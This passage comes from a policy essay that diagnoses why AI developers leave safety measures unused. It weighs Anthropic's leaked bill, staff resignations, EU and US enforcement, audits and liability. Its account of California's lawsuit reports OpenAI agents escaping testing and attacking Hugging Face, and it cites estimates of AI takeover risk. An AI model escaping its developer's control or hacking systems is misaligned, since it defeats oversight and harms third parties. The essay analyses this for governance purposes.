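Google and Meta have often opposed bills through trade groups, which may not represent each member's view. But a member that disagreed could say so, as Anthropic did when it endorsed SB 53, which much of the industry opposed. Meta also lobbied to limit the EU AI Act, and Google DeepMind opposed classifying general-purpose models as high-risk under it.

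In China, Alibaba helped write a binding standard on labelling AI-generated content. DeepSeek helped write a voluntary security standard for AI services, which does not mention frontier risks. This work does not show how either company would respond to a strict law on severe risks.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had privately circulated in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal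 court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was weaker in several ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The draft would have let outside evaluators certify themselves and barred the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for them. It would have required a court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have required it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Hashim preferred the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

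Anthropic had publicly asked for more. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The Decoder reported that this framework included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that developers could not choose a lenient one.

Competition is a poor explanation for the weak terms, because the law would have bound Anthropic's rivals equally. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. Anthropic had a recent reason to fear this, because in June the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's release.

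Anthropic initially called the contents of its draft bill "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, agreed that parts of the draft needed improvement. In a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Cimino said that the thresholds came from California law and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a bill that did not limit regulation. He promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended giving courts a meaningful standard for blocking models, because the government could abuse the power to block them.

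Mowshowitz was not satisfied, arguing that a dangerous model should be taken down before any debate about it, since some AI accidents may be irreversible. He thinks Anthropic must know this and has put its business interests first.

Commercial self-interest, fear of arbitrary government, and a guess about what Congress would pass could each explain the draft. A month later, Amodei published an essay proposing much tougher legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. But an essay commits Anthropic to less than a bill does, so the revised text of the draft will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a separate Senate bill on hold, but it is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic wanted that bill to be stronger or weaker.

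### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. Michael Jordan's complaint that people who resign over safety already have their stock options therefore does not apply to his time there. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too. According to Fortune (2026), giving up the Anthropic shares protected him from the charge that he stood to make millions.

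The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon believes what he wrote, but he could still be wrong. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would do so later because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

His account makes disbelief an unlikely main cause at either company. According to Harici, he said that senior people sound cautious in public but in private express the same fears he does. He also described what sometimes seemed like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead. If he is right, part of the competitive pressure comes from overestimating rivals, and better information about them could reduce that pressure.

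Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. A manager gains little by admitting this about his own team's work, so his statement deserves more weight than most. It also means that Anthropic's problem is partly a lack of knowledge, which a change in motives would not fix.

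Mrinank Sharma, who had led AI safety research at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*). He does not identify the pressures in the quoted passage, and they could come from rivals, customers or ordinary deadlines.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

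On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

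No court has ruled on these allegations, and some would fit more than one cause. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. If managers ignored the signs, they made a choice, but if they missed them, OpenAI's monitoring failed. The state also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from models during testing. That is weak evidence of carelessness, because testing a model without safeguards is a known safety measure. The quality of the test environment matters much more.

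OpenAI allegedly admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. With that many warnings, the company should have had time to correct the cause. But the total does not show how serious each case was, how many came before the Hugging Face attack or what OpenAI did afterwards.

Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, OpenAI did badly on the fourth test, though lawyers often advise a company under investigation to disclose as little as possible. If the case continues, OpenAI may have to hand over internal messages, which would be much better evidence than the complaint of what its managers knew and why they went ahead.

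### The leading cause at each developer

The verdicts below cover each developer's omissions as a whole, so a particular missing measure may have a different cause. None of the verdicts warrants high confidence.

| Developer | Leading cause | Second cause | Best evidence | Confidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Competition | Organisational failure | It adopts cheap measures and backs binding laws, but retreated from pausing alone | Moderate | A revised bill that still makes Anthropic's own models very hard to block |
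| OpenAI | Competition | Direct cost and delay | Its framework lets it relax precautions if a rival does | Low | Internal messages in which managers reject safeguards without regard to rivals |
| Google DeepMind | Direct cost and delay | Competition | It repeatedly omitted safety results and opposed laws that would bind its rivals | Low | Proof that its safety staff wanted to publish but had no authority |
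| Meta | Disbelief in the risk | Competition | Its leaders dismissed extreme risks for years, and it lobbied against several laws | Low | Safety work that shrinks as its models catch up |
| xAI | Ideology | Competition | A former employee's account, and sexualised images that continued after xAI's pledge | Low | Court documents in which speed or revenue decides the matter |
| Mistral | Disbelief in the risk | Lack of capacity | Its chief executive's statements, and missing policies that cost little | Moderate | Tests and policies that appear once it hires safety staff |
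| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai | Reliance on the government | Lack of capacity | They publish little about severe risks, and Chinese rules demand little | Low | A Chinese law requiring tests that the companies try and fail to carry out |

Competition is a good explanation for Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment, and the company's errors in training and testing look like organisational failure. The leaked bill fits neither cause. If Anthropic keeps seeking weak enforcement after rules bind its rivals, a wish to protect its business would become the better explanation.

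At OpenAI, competition is very hard to separate from an ordinary desire to grow, because both would lead the company to shorten tests and release models quickly. Its opposition to SB 1047 suggests it dislikes the cost of safety rules even when rivals bear it too, but its endorsement of SB 315 suggests it will accept rules that bind everyone. The Hugging Face attack also points to organisational failure, because a company gains nothing when its agents break into its own systems or a partner's.

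Google DeepMind's leaders may want more caution than its parent company, Google. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has said the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the biggest risk "could be missing out". If Google's executives set the launch dates, Google DeepMind might leave safety measures unused even though its leaders want them. Outsiders cannot distinguish this from a decision that the measures are too expensive while it remains unclear who can stop a release.

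Disbelief in the risks explains Meta's past behavior better than its current behavior. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg called AI deception one of the "longer-term theoretical risks", although he took bioweapons more seriously. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence work, warned before he joined that such systems could help rogue actors make bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure. Meta's framework has since become more detailed. A change of belief could explain this, but so could the approaching legal deadlines.

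Disbelief in AI risk is unlikely at xAI, given Musk's warnings and his support for SB 1047. Ideology can explain all of xAI's omissions only if the anonymous account of Musk's views is right, and a rush to catch up with rivals would produce much the same omissions.

Arthur Mensch's statements playing down extreme risks would normally be weak evidence of what he believes, because they help a company that wants light regulation. But he has also called the EU AI Act "workable", though far from ideal, and said that regulation is not Europe's biggest problem. If he were only pretending to doubt the risks to avoid regulation, he would probably have attacked the Act. Mistral's lack of policies is consistent with his stated views, but also with having too few people to write and enforce them.

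DeepSeek's silence is unusually hard to interpret. The Chinese government told the company not to speak to the media without approval, according to Reuters reporting that the Future of Life Institute cites. If China were to require tests for severe risks and DeepSeek complied within weeks, a shortage of staff could not have been its main obstacle. The conclusion about the group fits Z.ai least well. Its chief executive signed the call for a conditional ban on superintelligence, and the company later held back GLM-5.3 for testing.

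## Remedies matched to causes

A remedy works only if it changes whatever is stopping the developer. Proof that a danger is real may persuade a sceptic, but it doesn't provide money, staff or protection from rivals to a company that is already convinced. The table pairs each cause with the remedies that act on it most directly.

| Cause | Remedy | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in the risk | Demonstrations, outside risk assessment | Raises the developer's estimate of the danger |
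| Doubt that the measures work | Published trials, common standards | Shows how much risk a measure removes |
| Direct cost and delay | Cheaper techniques, shared tools | Lowers the price of adopting |
| Competition | Rules that bind all rivals, verified agreements | Stops rivals from gaining by going without |
| Ideology | Liability, law, customer requirements | Makes refusal expensive without changing anyone's mind |
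| Organisational failure | Audits, named owners, protected reporting | Finds lapses and makes someone responsible for them |
| Lack of capacity | Technical help, open tools | Supplies the missing skill or software |

Demonstrations can persuade people when arguments have not. Bengio had heard his colleagues' warnings for years, but he changed course only when ChatGPT convinced him that AI was much more advanced than he had assumed. He did not run a company that sold AI models, so a chief executive who does may be harder to persuade.

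A developer that doubts a measure needs trials that report failures as well as successes, and an agreed way to judge the results. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that companies now decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Two developers could then tell whether they disagreed about a measure or only about how to test it.

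Efforts to make safety techniques cheaper to run have a good record. Anthropic greatly reduced the computing its filters needed in about a year. The most ambitious proposal for dealing with competition is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Rodriguez and Cox summarise. In the scenario, the US and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement by AI and verify each other's compliance, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. Real diplomacy is far from such an agreement. The EU has backed a plan by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety, but the US opposes international regulation, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

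The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses organisational failure by requiring companies to assign responsibility for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Companies must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This would help with problems like the one in the hacking tests at Anthropic, where two companies each assumed that the tests were isolated.

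For developers that lack capacity, METR (2025) lists what a safety framework must contain under the EU code and California's SB 53, and gives example methods for some of the duties. A small company can start from that list instead of paying lawyers to compile one.

### Three mismatches

In autumn 2026 Bengio briefed the UN Security Council on the recent AI incidents. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also spoke, and Bengio writes that their speeches were very similar to his. Altman and Amodei would learn little from more evidence of danger, since they already warn about it in public, and falling behind would hurt their companies just as much. They might even hurry if the evidence convinced them that a less careful rival would cause a disaster. Such evidence would be more useful to sceptical developers and to legislators, who can bind every company at once.

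A subsidy fails for a different reason when a developer objects to a safety measure in principle. Suppose a filter costs $20 million and would save the developer $30 million in expected losses, but the developer's owner would give up $40 million to avoid restricting the model. If the government pays for the filter, the owner still declines because his $40 million objection outweighs the $30 million benefit. He might gladly accept money for weight security, but he would probably have bought that anyway. Even without a subsidy, a penalty of more than $30 million for not using the filter would change his decision. If ideology is the main cause at xAI, free filters would do little there. Pressure from regulators did at least change its stated policy on sexual images.

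A legal duty can be equally useless if the developer cannot carry it out. Suppose a law gives a start-up three months to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, but assembling a team of biologists takes nine. The start-up can break the law, delay the model by six months, or file a thin report that passes for a test. The thin report is the easiest choice, and a regulator with few biologists of its own may not notice. A larger fine would only give the start-up more reason to file one. Access to a government testing centre would let it run the test properly.

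### What the new laws require

| Rule | Date | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law since August 2026 | Signatories assess severe risks, write a framework and report on each model |
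| US government access | Executive order of June 2026 | Developers may give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release |

The EU code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists four risks that signatories must always manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Companies must send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

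Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion at the 3% rate. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a developer would make back in less than four hours if its new model earned an extra $200 million a month.

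The EU has so far used only its mildest powers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act even covers models that escape during testing. Staffing is another limit. The EU's evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and it may have to examine every leading developer.

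The American arrangement for government access to models before release is harder to assess. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model, so the government can clearly delay a release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) discusses this arrangement, which is voluntary on paper. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government's access has led developers to improve their safeguards or has only changed who gets a model first.

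### Whether practice changed

Developers' documents have changed more visibly than their decisions. Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its work matched the code. The Future of Life Institute found that the fuller safety frameworks companies published before the deadlines had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's text watermark is better evidence that law can change a product, although OpenAI did not make it a worldwide default.

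A law that holds companies to their published promises can encourage them to promise less. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the company gave other reasons, so the timing is weak evidence that the law was the cause. A law can avoid this by setting minimum duties itself, so that a company gains nothing by writing a vaguer framework.

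### Mistral under European law

Regulation may not solve the problem. Mistral is based in France and signed the EU code, yet the Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine developers.

Timing explains part of this. The institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could enforce the rules, so its grade reflects what Mistral did before the EU could fine it.

The law may also have required less of Mistral than its location suggests. The AI Act's safety duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Mistral says its Large 4 model, previewed on 6 October, has 49 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. Leading developers now train on tens of trillions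 of tokens, so the model could fall on either side of the threshold. Mistral itself makes the first judgement about which side it is on. The signatories of an open letter described in Uuk's November newsletter complain that the most demanding duties rest on such self-declarations, and ask the EU to develop ways to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

Mistral might also have met its duties privately, since the code requires companies to send their frameworks to the AI Office and the institute can grade only what it sees. But that would not explain Mistral's weak results on safety benchmarks, which measure how the models behave and which the institute also told Mistral to improve.

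Mistral Large 4 is a better test of the law. Mistral calls it state of the art among open models for important business work, including cybersecurity. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported its release on 29 October, after enforcement had begun. The AI Office can now ask for the model's hacking tests and the amount of computing used to train it. If Mistral had no such tests and produced them soon after a request, weak enforcement would have been a large part of the problem.

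Customers may influence Mistral more quickly than regulators do. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral dévoile un modèle ouvert pour contrôler les contenus générés par l'IA* reports that the company has released Shieldstral, an open model that checks AI-generated content against rules that developers write in ordinary language. Mistral can therefore do some safety work, at least on a tool that businesses can use. If European ministries bought AI only from developers that had passed an outside audit, Mistral would have a reason to seek one, regardless of Arthur Mensch's views on extinction risk.

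### Frontier AI auditing

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that governments require frontier AI audits in their purchasing rules. They define these as audits in which a third party, with deep and secure access to private information, rigorously verifies a company's claims about safety and security and compares its systems and practices with relevant standards. Audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

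The auditor would examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. The auditor could interview employees, read governance records, and inspect a model's internal workings and training. This makes audits well suited to organisational failure. An auditor could have checked whether Anthropic's hacking tests had internet access. At Google DeepMind, an auditor could ask who is able to stop a release, then look for a case where that person did so.

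Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, because audits can differ greatly in how much confidence they justify.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy reliance on what the company provides, mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More private information, less trust in the company's statements, a wider view of the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
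| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a fuller range of systems and risks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit can go out of date within days, so under one proposal its findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. New releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews.

The hardest problem is keeping auditors independent of the companies that pay them, since those companies can look for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo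 Research and an AI insurance company, which could gain business from its recommendations. That is a reason for strict independence rules, but not a reason to reject the basic idea, which financial auditing has long used.

Audits alone do little about competition. A company might learn exactly which safeguard it lacks and still fear that adding it alone would put it at a disadvantage. But audits do supply the trusted inspector that an agreement between rivals needs.

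### Liability and certification

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) aims to make safety measures financially worthwhile. It argues that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the US, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not merely by what is common. Its example is a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but the court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of the duty of care.

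By this reasoning, a developer could not excuse a missing filter by showing that its rivals had none either. The filter in the earlier example would have prevented damage worth 25 times its direct cost, so leaving it out looks negligent even though it made commercial sense. The argument helps with competition and with harm that falls on other people. It also works on an owner who dislikes filters, since he would want to avoid paying damages even if he disagreed with the court.

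Kierans and colleagues also suggest limiting the liability of developers that obtain a safety certificate. They borrow the idea from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for American nuclear accidents. The right cap is hard to choose. A cap of $50 billion would give a company with only $30 billion no reason to seek a certificate. A cap of $10 billion would, but victims of a large accident could receive up to $20 billion less. Limiting liability is worthwhile only if certification makes accidents much rarer.

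Documentation has mixed effects too. Kierans and colleagues report that judges, lawyers and insurers told nuclear researchers that good records of risk management could reduce a company's liability. But a memo that describes a danger can help a victim prove that managers knew about it. Companies will write honest memos only if courts treat ignoring a warning much more harshly than investigating it and misjudging it.

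### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Employees can press for safety measures without waiting for a law. On 8 October 2026 Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. He argues that safety work there does not slow a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that each company must win because only it would use the technology morally. He has a stake in this advice, since he wants people to join organisations like his LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

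Bengio grants that staff have real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. Those who remain can speak up and install safety measures that need few resources, as Buck Shlegeris recommends. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning. But staying can become a habit. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as possible.

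Whether someone should work at an AI company or on rules for all of them depends partly on why the company leaves safety measures unused. If the company is disorganised, an employee who finds and fixes lapses is valuable. If the cause is competition, that employee can still make safeguards cheaper but cannot remove the competitive pressure. They may do more good by helping to write or enforce rules for every company. Benton chose something in between when he left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, where he can use what he learned to evaluate AI companies from outside.

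Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has estimated how much such efforts matter. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes several levels of political will. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of extensive safety work. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He originally put the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E.

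He has since raised the figure for Plan A to about 19% and left Plan D at about 45%. Strong political will would therefore cut the risk by about 58%, compared with 84% in his first estimate. He thinks the result depends heavily on how well governments carry out the plan. These are one person's judgements, and nobody has data that could confirm them.

If every safety-minded employee left and nothing else changed, a company might move from Plan D to Plan E, which would raise the risk by 30 percentage points on Greenblatt's original figures. Bengio would reply that the departures would also slow the companies and strengthen the people trying to restrain them. That is plausible if many employees leave together and say why. One person who leaves quietly probably achieves much less, especially if the company hires a replacement who worries less about safety.

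### Acting when the cause is uncertain

A remedy that works moderately well for several causes can be a better choice than one that works very well for only one. Suppose a binding rule has an 80% chance of success if competition is the cause and none otherwise, while an audit backed by technical help has a 50% chance whatever the cause. An observer who is 50% sure that competition is the cause should prefer the audit, because the rule has only a 40% chance overall. The rule becomes the better choice once the observer is more than 62.5% sure.

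| Remedy | Causes it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits with private access | Disbelief, doubt, organisational failure | The company may choose a lenient auditor |
| Incident reports shared between developers | Disbelief, doubt, organisational failure | Companies may hide or overlook incidents |
| Free, maintained safety tools | Direct cost, lack of capacity | An unwilling developer can ignore them |
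| A legal duty with technical help | Competition, ideology, lack of capacity | The regulator needs enough skilled staff |

Regulators can also use cheap remedies to investigate why a developer leaves a safety measure unused. If a regulator offers free biology testing and the developer accepts at once, the developer probably lacked the capacity to do it alone. If the developer refuses, the regulator has lost little and has a stronger case for requiring the tests.

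Under any of these remedies, a developer can satisfy the people checking it without reducing the danger. Kierans and colleagues describe how Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise.

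Inspectors can make pretence harder by checking results as well as documents. A company can write a policy on isolated testing in an afternoon, but an inspector who picks a test at random and tries to reach the internet from inside it will quickly find out whether the company follows it. Inspectors also have to vary what they check, because a developer that knows the checks in advance can prepare for those and neglect the rest.
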